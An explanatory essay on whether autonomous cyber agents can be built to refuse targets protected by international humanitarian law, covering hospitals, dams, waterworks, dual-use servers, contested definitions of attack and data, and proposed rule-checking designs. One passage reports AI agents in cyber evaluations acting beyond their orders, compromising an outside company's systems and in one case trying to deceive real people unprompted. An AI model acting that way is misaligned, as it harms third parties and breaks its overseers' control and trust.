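# Can autonomous cyber agents be built to refuse legally protected targets?

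## What protected targets and autonomous cyber agents are

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. IHL forbids attacks on civilians and civilian property, and it gives extra protection to some things, such as hospitals. These rules also apply to attacks through computer networks. Armed forces have begun to invest in AI software that can navigate an enemy's networks with little human direction. The legal scholar Haataja notes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (2024) that Australia's plans include AI-supported capabilities for both offence and defence.

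Suppose an army sends such an agent to disable the computer network its enemy uses to supply fuel and ammunition. The agent breaks in, moves from machine to machine and, while no person is watching, reaches a server that holds the supply schedules. The server also holds a civilian hospital's patient records, because the enemy's army and the hospital rent space from the same hosting company. If the agent shuts the server down, the supply trucks stop, and the hospital's doctors lose access to allergies, blood groups and surgery lists.

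Even if the commander wants to obey the law, the agent may fail to recognise the hospital, because a server doesn't display a red cross and the records may be in a database with an uninformative name. If the army has built in a limit that stops the agent at hospitals, outsiders may have no way to check that the limit exists or is still switched on. The army may also come to regret the limit, since an enemy who learns of it has a reason to keep supply schedules next to patient records. Recognising hospitals, verifying the limit and keeping it in place are separate problems, so even an agent that recognised every hospital would not protect them if its owner removed the limit.

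### When the law applies, and to whom

IHL applies only in armed conflict, meaning fighting between states or sustained fighting that involves organised armed groups. It does not cover a gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom in peacetime, which is a crime, or a state that copies a foreign ministry's email in peacetime, which is spying. *Cyber operations and harmful information*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to promote and strengthen IHL, reports that cyber operations of recent years took place mainly outside armed conflicts. Other international rules, on the use of force, intervention and sovereignty, still restrain states in peacetime, and they are Haataja's main subject. A limit that matched IHL exactly would not protect a hospital in a country at peace, so a careful builder would probably make the limit broader.

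In July 2026, the ICRC told a United Nations forum on the security of information technology that states and armed groups use digital means in many of today's wars (*Global Mechanism on ICTs*, 2026). The law binds both, as well as people who act on their instructions. According to the ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), a state remains responsible for its own agents even if it has them pose as independent hackers.

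International humanitarian law (IHL) binds people and states, not software. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a book from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, think the right question is whether humans and states can comply with the law while using an autonomous system, not whether the system itself can comply. On this view, "an agent that obeys IHL" is shorthand, because the commander who launches the agent is the one who obeys or breaks the law. A built-in limit is one way for the commander to obey it.

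Liivoja and Väljataga and the ICRC disagree about how much legal judgement a commander may hand over to a machine. Liivoja and Väljataga hold that an operator may entrust a legally required assessment to any system technically able to make it. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) leaves certain technical tasks to machines but reserves for humans the determination that an attack is lawful. These views differ widely on agents that pick their own targets but less on a built-in limit, because such a limit can stop an attack but cannot authorise one. A human still has to decide that everything else on the network is a lawful target.

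### Three principles and a shared server

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell military objectives from civilian objects and to attack only military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. For example, an army may disable the computers that direct enemy artillery, but not a bank's payment system to make civilians miserable.

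Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a controller at an electrical substation might serve both a radar station and the pumps of a city's waterworks. Before disabling it, the attacker has to weigh the loss of the radar against the loss of the city's water, including how long the outage would last.

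Under the rule of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose the means that spare civilians most, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In a network, this could mean finding out what else runs on a machine before attacking it, or locking one account instead of wiping the disk when either would work.

The server in the logistics case shows why "refuse protected targets" is a hard instruction to follow. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI explains that a technology company's property is civilian to begin with, but can become a military objective if a warring party uses it in a way that meets the test above. Because it carries the supply schedules, the server may have become a dual-use object, one that serves both civilians and armed forces. It also still holds the hospital's records, and the parties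 must respect and protect medical services. The lawful course may therefore be to leave the server alone or to disable only the schedules. An agent with a simple rule to stop at hospitals would always leave the server alone, even if disabling the schedules were lawful.

States have not agreed whether civilian data are protected as civilian objects, or whether an operation that disables a system without physical damage counts as an "attack". Both questions can apply to the same server. States are still working on them, and the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) cites both a resolution on protecting civilians adopted by the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent and a further document in preparation.

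### What makes software an autonomous agent

An autonomous cyber agent is software that pursues a goal in computer networks and chooses its own steps without a person approving each one. A fixed program, such as a conventional computer worm, follows instructions its author wrote in advance, such as what to do if a machine runs a certain product. It takes account of a hospital only if its author foresaw that it might reach one. When a person steers the tool, they can notice the word "oncology" in a file name and stop.

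A current agent receives a goal, such as disabling the supply network, and then works in a loop. An AI model reads the result of the last step and chooses the next one, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The decision about the server happens inside this loop, in a situation that the developers did not foresee and the operator cannot see, so any limit has to work there.

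Most published definitions are looser than this. Liivoja and Väljataga call a system autonomous if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. They add that autonomy comes in degrees and belongs to particular functions, so a program may move between machines autonomously but depend entirely on a person to choose its target. Haataja defines "autonomous cyber capabilities" as software that pursues a predetermined goal without direct or real-time human control. Articles on the law of armed conflict use the same phrase for software agents that carry out specific tasks through cyberspace without real-time human control or oversight. "Specific tasks" fits narrow assignments better than broad goals, but neither this definition nor Haataja's requires AI. An ordinary firewall meets Haataja's definition, as does Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that disrupted Iran's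 uranium enrichment.

Some computer scientists define autonomy more strictly. Haataja quotes the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has learned. Haataja does not adopt this requirement, arguing that effects matter in law, whatever technique produced them, and describes autonomy as a form of control that people exercise in advance. Target restrictions fit that description well, since people set them before the agent acts. But the broad definitions cover both fixed programs and large AI models, which differ in how well they can be checked. A reviewer can read a fixed program line by line and work out what it will do when it encounters a hospital's systems, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a large AI model.

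The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the physical battlefield. It covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, after their sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal that matches a general target profile. A cyber agent has to rely on file names, addresses and traffic instead. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. These limits do not carry over easily to cyber agents, and none of them holds on a rented server. Diplomats and officials have largely discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations separately, and Haataja notes that US policy on autonomy in weapons expressly excludes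 cyberspace systems.

### What agents could do by late 2026

Tests in 2026 showed that AI models can attack simulated networks on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds these networks. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. This network had stronger defences, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed at every attempt. That month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

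Evaluators differ on how far the ability extends. The AI security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports success in expert-led trials against a hardened browser and operating system, and the company rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, its first model to receive that rating. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, or may have given the model different amounts of help. Either way, the model could breach a moderately defended network, which is what many hospitals and hosting companies have.

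An agent can be skilled at breaking into systems and still exceed its orders. OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Abdullahi reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in permissive tests that touched real external systems. In one case, an agent tried to deceive real people without being told to, according to Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026). A commander therefore cannot assume that an agent will encounter only the systems named in its orders.

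### Refusals, outside limits and two kinds of error

A target restriction is any limit, in the agent or in the software around it, that stops the agent from acting against protected objects. A refusal is a restriction in which the AI model declines the task because of its training. Other restrictions operate outside the model, such as a filter that blocks connections to certain addresses, a second program that checks each proposed step, or a rule that a person must approve some actions.

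At the shared server, a model that refuses would read a few records, infer that they belong to patients and stop. An outside limit would be a filter that blocks connections to any address on a no-strike list, a military register of places and systems that forces must not attack, whatever step the model had picked. Refusal can protect a hospital that nobody listed, but it depends on the model interpreting what it finds correctly. The filter is predictable, but it would not protect the server if the list had only the hospital's street address.

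Commercial developers already combine the two. OpenAI trains its models to refuse and adds classifiers, separate programs that watch for misuse. In its tests with requests designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The supplier also decides which limits apply to which customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of cyber test requests and the version for vetted defenders answered 2%, as OpenAI was releasing another, less restricted model to defenders. AISI ran its December tests with the cyber safeguards disabled. These refusals depend on the kind of help requested and how trustworthy the customer is, whereas protection under IHL depends on the target. An army with its own licence or its own model would be the trusted customer, so a high refusal rate in misuse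 tests is weak evidence of what an agent would do when it reached the hospital's records.

A restriction can fail in two ways. The agent may wrongly treat a protected object as open to attack (a missed protected target), or it may decline a lawful target or task (a false refusal). OpenAI expects its own safeguards to cause some false refusals and warns that they may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, an agent that declines every task will never attack a hospital, but it will also refuse all lawful work.

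Reducing false refusals can lead an agent to miss more protected targets, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 systems, of which 20 are protected and 980 are lawful targets. If it misses 5% of the protected systems and wrongly declines 10% of the lawful targets, it hits one protected system and leaves 98 lawful targets alone. The commander then has the threshold loosened until false refusals fall to 2%, or about 20 systems. If misses rise to 25% as a result, the agent hits five protected systems. The commander notices false refusals the same day but may never hear about the patients harmed by the misses.

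Counting errors this way assumes that each system has a right answer. A server that holds only a hospital's records usually has one. For the shared server, the answer depends on what the army gains, what the patients lose and whether the agent could have disabled only the schedules. Two competent military lawyers might well disagree.

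## What the law would require an agent to recognise

Software can apply a legal rule by looking up the target on a list prepared in advance, or by judging how the enemy is using the target and what will happen to civilians if it stops working. A list is easier to build and test. But most protections in IHL depend on how an object is used or what attacking it would cause, as well as on what kind of object it is, and its use and the likely consequences can change quickly.

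The exceptions to these protections permit attacks but never require them. An agent that ignored every exception would be stricter than the law, so its owner would forgo some lawful targets without breaking any rule. Gaps in a list of protected objects are more serious, because the law also protects objects that nobody thought to list.

### Which states the rules bind

The most detailed rules on targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers wars between states. Its parties include China, Russia, North Korea, Syria, Australia, Japan, South Korea and most NATO members, but not the United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan or Turkey. The law professor Michael Schmitt explains in *Attacking Dams* (2022), published in West Point's Articles of War, that the Protocol's article on dams applies only if both sides are parties. If Australia fought Iran, the article would not bind Australia,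 although Australia could follow it as policy. An agent built to follow exactly what the law requires would therefore need to know which states were fighting each other.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind every state, including those outside the Protocol. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law that also binds all states. Custom also protects medical services and the food and water that civilians need to survive, but its protection of dams is weaker.

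Lawyers applying international law to computer networks usually start from the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017). In it, a group of international experts working with NATO's cyber defence centre restated existing law as numbered rules. The Manual is not legally binding, but governments cite it, and some openly reject parts of it.

### Medical units

Article 19 of the First Geneva Convention obliges the parties to a conflict to respect and protect the armed forces' medical units. The Fourth Convention protects civilian hospitals, and Article 12 of Additional Protocol I covers both military units and authorised civilian ones. The ICRC's *Protection of Medical Personnel, Units and Transports During Armed Conflict* explains how these duties apply to cyber operations. The duty to respect forbids any undue interference with a hospital's work, including interference that only slows it down. Disabling a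 hospital's IT is therefore unlawful, as is deleting, altering or encrypting its patient data. The duty to protect requires a party that learns of a serious cyber threat to a hospital to take feasible steps against it. A target restriction can help a party meet the duty to respect, but it does not help defend hospitals against such threats.

Under Article 21 of the First Convention and Article 13 of the Protocol, a medical unit loses its protection only if it commits acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian function. Launching cyber operations from a hospital's computers could be such an act. Even then, the protection ends only after the other side has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the hospital has ignored it. Treating wounded soldiers is not a harmful act, so an agent could not infer anything about the hospital's status from soldiers' names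 in the patient records. The matching Tallinn rules are 131 on medical units, 132 on their computers, networks and data, and 134 on loss of protection.

A list works fairly well for hospitals because they rarely move and health ministries know where they are. But Liivoja points out in Articles of War's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) that not every medical facility or humanitarian organisation qualifies for the special protection of medical services. A facility that doesn't qualify is normally still a civilian object, but it loses that status more easily. The special protection also covers a hospital's data wherever the hospital stores it, so the list would have to include rented servers. A digital emblem could eventually mark such systems, but it would not create the protection.

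In the first case, an agent reaches a hospital server that holds only patient records and plans to encrypt them because the hospital treats enemy soldiers. This is unlawful for every state because the duty to respect medical units covers interference of any kind, whether or not encryption is an "attack" or data is an "object".

Suppose the agent discovers that someone is using the server to break into its own side's military networks. The army can immediately block the incoming traffic at its own end, but it may not disable the server until it has given a warning and the hospital has failed to act on it. The agent could not learn from the server whether headquarters has sent a warning or what deadline it set. If the deadline passes, the commander must still weigh the harm to patients and choose the means that harms them least, such as closing the intruder's account and leaving the records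 intact. An agent could follow a rule never to disable the server, and a human could handle the rare exception.

### Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations if the attack may release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe losses among civilians. The ban holds even if the installation is a military objective, and it extends to other military objectives at or near the site. Schmitt writes that once the ban applies, military advantage cannot justify an attack, whereas under the proportionality rule it can. The ban also applies at a lower level of risk, since a release has to be objectively foreseeable but not probable.

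A dam or dyke loses this protection only if the enemy uses it for something other than its normal function, that use gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end the support. For example, a road along the top of a dam could become an essential route for troops. A nuclear power station can lose protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Even after protection ends, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release.

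The installations protected by Article 56 are the easiest of the law's protected targets to list, because they are large, fixed and shown on maps. The list would also be short, since the article excludes oil storage, which some states wanted it to cover, and chemical plants, which fall under the ordinary rules. But a list cannot establish whether a flood would cause "severe" losses. The ICRC's commentary leaves that to common sense and good faith, guided by facts such as the terrain and how close people live. About 1,300 people died when British bombers breached the Möhne and Eder dams in the Second World War, which was plainly severe, but breaching a dam in an empty valley might kill nobody.

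The United States has long opposed Article 56. A State Department lawyer explained in 1987 that the US military wanted to keep the option of destroying parts of an enemy's power grid, including hydroelectric and nuclear stations. The customary rule is less strict than Article 56. It requires an attacker to take "particular care" with these installations (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*), and Tallinn Rule 140 uses the same wording. Article 15 of Additional Protocol II, which applies to civil wars that meet the protocol's threshold, bans such attacks without the exceptions in Article 56. An agent that followed only the letter of the law might therefore have to be stricter in a civil war than in a war between states.

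In the second case, a hydroelectric dam supplies power to an enemy air-defence headquarters, and a town lies downstream. An agent with access to the dam's control system could either release the reservoir or only stop the generators.

Releasing the water would be an attack under any interpretation of the term, because it would foreseeably drown people. If both states are parties to the Protocol, Article 56 forbids it. Its exception probably doesn't help the attacker, since generating electricity is arguably a hydroelectric dam's normal function. If either state is not a party, the attacker has to show that the dam is a military objective, take particular care, and weigh the expected deaths against the loss of power to the headquarters. With a town below the dam, the deaths would almost certainly be excessive.

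Stopping the generators could be lawful if they are a military objective and the power cut would not do excessive harm to other users. But between parties to the Protocol, the attacker must also rule out any foreseeable release of water, for instance one caused by the operators losing control of the gates. Whether the attacker can do so depends on how the particular dam is engineered. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, notes that attackers have difficulty mapping the consequences of a cyber attack, partly because the enemy may have hidden how its system works. An agent that cannot rule out a release should not attack the control system.

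### Food, water and other necessities

Article 54 of Additional Protocol I protects objects that civilians cannot survive without. It names food, farmland, crops, livestock, irrigation works, and drinking-water installations and supplies, but only as examples. A party may not attack, destroy, remove or disable them in order to deny civilians or the enemy their value as sustenance, whatever its motive. Tallinn Rule 141 applies the ban to cyber operations and, like the medical rule, covers more than attacks. *Scenario 29*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), adds that the protection extends to the data these objects need to function, so that data is protected here whether or not it counts as an object itself.

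The rule has two main exceptions. One covers supplies that sustain only the enemy's armed forces, which is hardly ever true of a waterworks. The other covers objects that directly support military action, but it does not apply if the attacker expects the attack to starve civilians or force them to move. A state defending its own territory against invasion may also destroy such objects in areas it controls, if imperative military necessity requires it.

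A list could include waterworks and grain stores, but not the attacker's purpose in disabling them. People at headquarters know that purpose but may not state it in the agent's instructions. An agent told only to "shut down pump station 4" can't tell whether its commander wants to deny people water or to stop the enemy from flooding a road, so it would have to refuse in both cases.

*Scenario 29* describes a fictional war in which two water plants serve a capital city and army camps. The first plant pipes drinking water directly to the camps, which makes it a military objective. Contaminating its water is still unlawful, because the harm would reach the whole city and the plant has special protection. The second plant treats sewage, which keeps a river clean enough for soldiers to drink from. *Scenario 29* concludes that this helps the army too indirectly to make the plant a military objective.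 The two plants run on similar control systems, and their legal status differs because of a judgement about how directly each helps the army.

### Ordinary civilian and dual-use objects

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, like Rules 99 and 100 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives. A complete list of protected objects is therefore impossible, because it would have to include every shop, router and school timetable in the country. A list of approved targets, with everything else off limits, fits the rule better. That list still goes out of date, because an object must meet the test for a military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A depot that the enemy emptied last week may no longer qualify.

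Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt about whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. An autonomous agent should therefore hold back when it is uncertain. Tallinn Rule 102 is weaker because it requires only a careful assessment before the attacker decides that the object has a military use. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold, so if an agent reports a 70% probability of military use, someone must still decide whether the remaining 30% counts as doubt under the law.

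Dual-use objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes, are the hardest to specify. Under Tallinn Rule 101, a dual-use object is a military objective if it meets the usual test. Its civilian use then counts in assessing proportionality and precautions. Schmitt describes dual-use systems as pervasive in cyberspace. A legal view from Ukraine's defence ministry, published by Articles of War (2026), describes armed forces using the same civilian-owned networks to fight on land, at sea and in the air.

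Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, writes in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that not every military use of civilian infrastructure makes it a military objective, and that sometimes only part of it becomes one. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) advise technology companies to keep military and civilian customers on separate parts of their systems where feasible. An agent could then respect the boundary by using a simple list. Without that separation, it has to work out which part of a shared system the army uses.

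### When disabling a system counts as an attack

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, an operation is an attack only if it involves "violence against the adversary". Proportionality and most of the rules on precautions apply only to attacks. Whether those rules apply to an operation that switches off a civilian network without breaking anything therefore depends on what counts as "violence".

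Liivoja arranges the possible definitions of a cyber attack from narrow to wide. Under the narrowest, a cyber operation is an attack only if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage physical objects. The second also counts lost function as damage if the owner has to replace parts. Under the third, disabling the system is enough, and the widest definition also includes corrupting or destroying data. Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual takes the narrowest definition, the only one that all the Manual's experts accepted. Most of them also accepted the second, and a minority wanted to go further.

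Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions. They class six as restrictive (Australia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and twelve as expansive, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan and Slovenia. The other six have not taken a side. Most governments have not commented on the question.

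The wording behind these labels is sometimes loose. Israel says outright that only physical harm counts, while Britain refers to effects "the same or similar" to those of physical force. New Zealand counts a loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and call the position restrictive, but CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand among the states that take the wider view. Engineers would need the New Zealand government to clarify its wording before they could build a limit from it.

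The statements of 2025 and 2026 have not closed the gap. Colombia and Slovenia joined the expansive group in 2025. According to Liivoja, Ukraine's recent Green Paper accepts physical harm and the need to replace parts, and presents this as a middle position. The United States has told states to consider both physical and non-physical effects but has not set a threshold. Bobenrieth, of the US Army, argues that Washington should update its doctrine. Kozyulin writes in *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations* (2026) that Russia and China hold that many key rules of IHL are not applied to cyber incidents in practice and need clarification. Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, personally favours extending IHL to operations that disable systems without destroying them.

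Israel defends the narrow reading by arguing that lawyers have never treated electronic jamming, economic sanctions or the seizure of property as attacks, although all of them can hurt civilians. Ireland replies that, on this reading, an operation to knock out a civilian electricity or banking network might escape the rules that protect civilians. Scholars who favour the wider reading include Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), in *Twenty years on*, Ido Kilovaty and Biggio. The Protocol gives them some support, since Article 52 mentions "neutralisation" alongside destruction when it defines a military objective.

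The wide reading also needs a limit, or a blocked website would count as an attack. Under France's limit, a temporary loss of service is an attack if the enemy has to act to restore the system, for example by reinstalling a network, but merely making a propaganda site unavailable is not. To apply this test, an agent would have to predict whether the enemy's technicians would need to repair anything. Costa Rica counts ransomware as an attack even though its effects are reversible.

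States also disagree about which rules apply to an operation that is not an attack. CCDCOE holds that a party may still direct such an operation only against military objectives. Israel applies the targeting rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions only to attacks. On either view, special protections and the duty of constant care to spare civilians still apply. The United States adds that an operation that seizes or destroys enemy property without being an attack must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war. This requirement may matter a great deal for an agent that wipes disks, and Bobenrieth counts the rules on destruction and seizure among those that lawyers have overlooked.

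### Whether data is a protected object

Only 11 states had addressed whether data is an object in the positions that Biggio and Kastelic studied. Israel and Denmark say it is not, because objects are visible and tangible. Seven states disagree, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, and two want more study. Among scholars, Ori Pomson has defended the narrow view, and Kubo Mačák and Heather Harrison Dinniss have argued for a wider one. The ICRC would at least protect essential civilian data, such as bank accounts, tax records and election lists. Even Israel and Denmark accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical objects.

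Biggio and Kastelic apply both readings to an imagined operation against a power grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing civilian social security data. If the operation causes fires, it is an attack under either reading, but under the narrow reading the commander counts only the burnt buildings and servers as civilian harm, not the lost social security data. If the operation only deletes data, it is not an attack under the narrow reading. Under the wide reading, all the rules apply, and code that spreads through both centres without distinguishing civilian data from military data would be indiscriminate.

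Whether data counts as an object changes what the agent has to recognise. If it doesn't, the potential targets are machines and buildings, and a list of machines might be enough. If it does, the agent must tell military files from civilian files on the same machine. Article 57 may require the attacker to attack only the military files, if that would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

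An agent built on the wide reading of both terms would be lawful on either reading, but it would refuse some targets that states such as Israel regard as lawful. States may still narrow the gap between the readings. Zhou reports that Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a draft document on these questions in April 2026 and planned to finish it by the end of the year. The ICRC says the final text will draw on consultations with more than 100 states and other participants. In July the ICRC also urged states to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities need additional legal limits, as reported in *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026), from the digital policy project CADE.

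In the third case, a substation supplies an enemy airbase and a city of 300,000 people. An agent can cut the line to the base or shut down the whole substation for two days. Neither option would break any equipment.

The line to the base is a military objective if cutting it would hamper the enemy's air operations. If the base has a week's fuel for its generators, a two-day power cut may offer no definite advantage, in which case the line is not a lawful target. If it does offer one, cutting the line alone is lawful on both readings, as long as nothing civilian depends on it.

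On the wide reading, shutting down the substation is an attack. Cutting one line would achieve the same result with much less harm to civilians, so the rule of precautions forbids the larger shutdown if the smaller one is feasible. If it isn't, the commander has to weigh two days without power in the city against the loss of the base. The harm to civilians includes indirect effects such as deaths in intensive care and dry taps.

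On the narrow reading, whether the shutdown is an attack depends on its expected effect on the city's hospitals. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States count foreseeable indirect harm when they decide whether an operation is an attack. If the commander expects patients to die because the backup generators will fail, the shutdown is an attack and the analysis is the same as on the wide reading. If the commander expects only dark streets and spoiled food, a state such as Denmark could say that no attack has taken place, which leaves constant care and the special protections as the main limits. An agent would therefore need to know how much diesel the hospitals have for their generators before it could tell which rules applied.

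The table sets out what each rule would demand of software. "AP I" stands for Additional Protocol I.

| Rule | Trigger | Exception | Would a fixed list suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical units: First Geneva Convention Arts. 19 and 21; AP I Arts. 12 and 13; Tallinn Rules 131, 132 and 134 | Any undue interference with medical work, including with patient data | Harmful acts outside the humanitarian function, after an ignored warning | Largely, if it covers data held elsewhere and a human handles the exception |
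| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations: AP I Art. 56 | An attack that may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses | Regular, significant and direct military support that only an attack can end; for dams and dykes, also use outside their normal function | Yes for naming the sites; no for nearby targets or for predicting a release |
| The same sites under custom: Rule 42; Tallinn Rule 140 | Any attack on the site or on installations near it | None to the duty of particular care, but an attack can be lawful | Only to raise an alarm; the decision needs judgement |
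| Objects indispensable to survival: AP I Art. 54; Tallinn Rule 141 | Destroying or disabling them to deny their value as sustenance | Supplies for armed forces only; direct military support, unless civilians would starve or have to move; defence of a state's own territory | Partly; it can name waterworks but not the attacker's purpose |
| Ordinary civilian objects: AP I Art. 52; Tallinn Rules 99, 100 and 102 | An attack on anything that is not a military objective | The object becomes a military objective; in doubt, AP I presumes that it has not | No; a list of approved targets works better but needs constant checking |
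| Dual-use objects: AP I Arts. 51, 52 and 57; Tallinn Rules 101 and 113 | An attack on a military objective that also serves civilians | None; the attack is lawful only if civilian harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions | No |

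## Proposed designs for building legal limits into software

Proposals to build the laws of war into software started with armed robots. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) described a component that checks each use of lethal force before a robot carries it out and blocks any that would break the rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought robots might one day tell lawful targets from unlawful ones better than soldiers can. Later proposals cover whole targeting systems and cyber agents. Lawyers disagree about whether software may apply the law without a person watching.

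### The ethical governor

The governor sits between the robot's control system and its weapons. Arkin named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Its rules are logical statements of two kinds. Prohibitions state when the robot must not fire, and come from the laws of war or a force's own rules of engagement. Obligations state when it must fire, for example at enemy convoys inside the mission area, and come only from the rules of engagement.

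When the control system proposes to fire, the governor compares the robot's certainty about the target with a threshold that people set before the mission. It then checks the prohibitions. If one applies, it blocks the shot and tells the operator which one. If none applies, it checks whether the robot's orders oblige it to fire, and blocks the shot if they don't. Finally, it searches for a weapon and release position that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the governor blocks the shot.

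Arkin and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the zone where the drone could fire. The governor blocked the attack under a rule protecting cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose an option that spared both buildings but could still kill the people in the taxi.

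The cemetery rule is stricter than the law, which forbids attacks on cultural property but not every attack near it. The proportionality rule departs further from the law. The prototype ranks targets from 1 to 5 and permits a fixed level of civilian harm for each rank, including "high" harm at rank 5. No treaty sets such levels, and Arkin and colleagues call their values hypothetical.

The simulation also gave the software the facts that are hardest to obtain, including where the hospital was and how far the damage from each weapon would spread. Arkin and colleagues say a major assumption of their research is that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. A cyber agent would start with less information. The drone's software could check whether the hospital was inside a circle around the point of impact, but nobody can draw such a circle around a rented server,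 because the harm spreads to every service that depends on it, wherever that service is.

Each rule in the governor can also be switched on or off, so that operators can choose the rules for a mission and override some of them. Changing the stored laws of war requires a special two-key permission, but the owner can still remove any of the limits.

### Learned recognition and written rules

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed a system that would do a commander's whole job of choosing targets and weapons, with the legal tests built in. The system follows the steps that US and NATO commanders use: setting goals, selecting a target and a weapon, and assessing the attack's results.

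Kwik and colleagues propose combining learned models, such as neural networks, with written rules. Their design uses the models to describe the situation, because they can adapt to a complicated battlefield, and the rules to apply the law, because people can follow the reasoning.

The learned part lists the actions open to the system, predicts the possible results of each one and how likely they are, and scores those results for military advantage and civilian harm. People would rate a set of possible results by hand and train the scoring model on those ratings. The written part then applies the legal tests to the scores. The system rejects any action that fails a test and ranks the rest by military advantage.

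The proportionality test is a single line. An action is lawful if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

where *IH* is the incidental harm expected to civilians, *MA* is the expected military advantage, and *p* is the highest ratio the user will accept. A further test picks the action with the lowest ratio, to satisfy the duty to minimise civilian harm.

The server that holds both supply schedules and patient records shows how the two parts depend on each other. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and, again with invented numbers, the learned part scores shutting down the server at 10 for advantage and 6 for harm, and deleting only the schedules at 8 and 1. The ratios are 0.6 and 0.125, so the written part rejects the shutdown and chooses the deletion. Now suppose the learned part fails to recognise the patient records and scores the harm from a shutdown at 1. The shutdown's ratio falls to 0.1, so the system chooses it over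 deleting the schedules. The hospital loses its records even though the written part worked correctly.

An advantage of written rules is that a lawyer can check them. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives that offer similar advantages to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues' formula for this rule selects the less harmful target if the advantages are similar and the other target if they differ, although the article does not cover the second case. A reader can find this error in a few minutes, whereas a similar one inside a neural network could go unnoticed for years.

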